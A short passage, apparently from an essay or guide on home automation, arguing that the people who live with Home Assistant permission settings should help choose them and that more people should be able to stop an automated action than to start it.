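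The person who sets the permissions may be setting them for other people. In Home Assistant, this is usually the administrator, who may be the member of the household most enthusiastic about automation and least bothered by its mistakes. A carer may choose settings that reduce their own work. The person who lives with the settings should help choose them. An owner who never opens the settings has in effect accepted the manufacturer's defaults.

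More people should be able to stop an action than to start it. It may be inappropriate for a guest to turn on the heating, but if a fan starts blowing on her because of something she said, she should be able to turn it off by saying "Stop".
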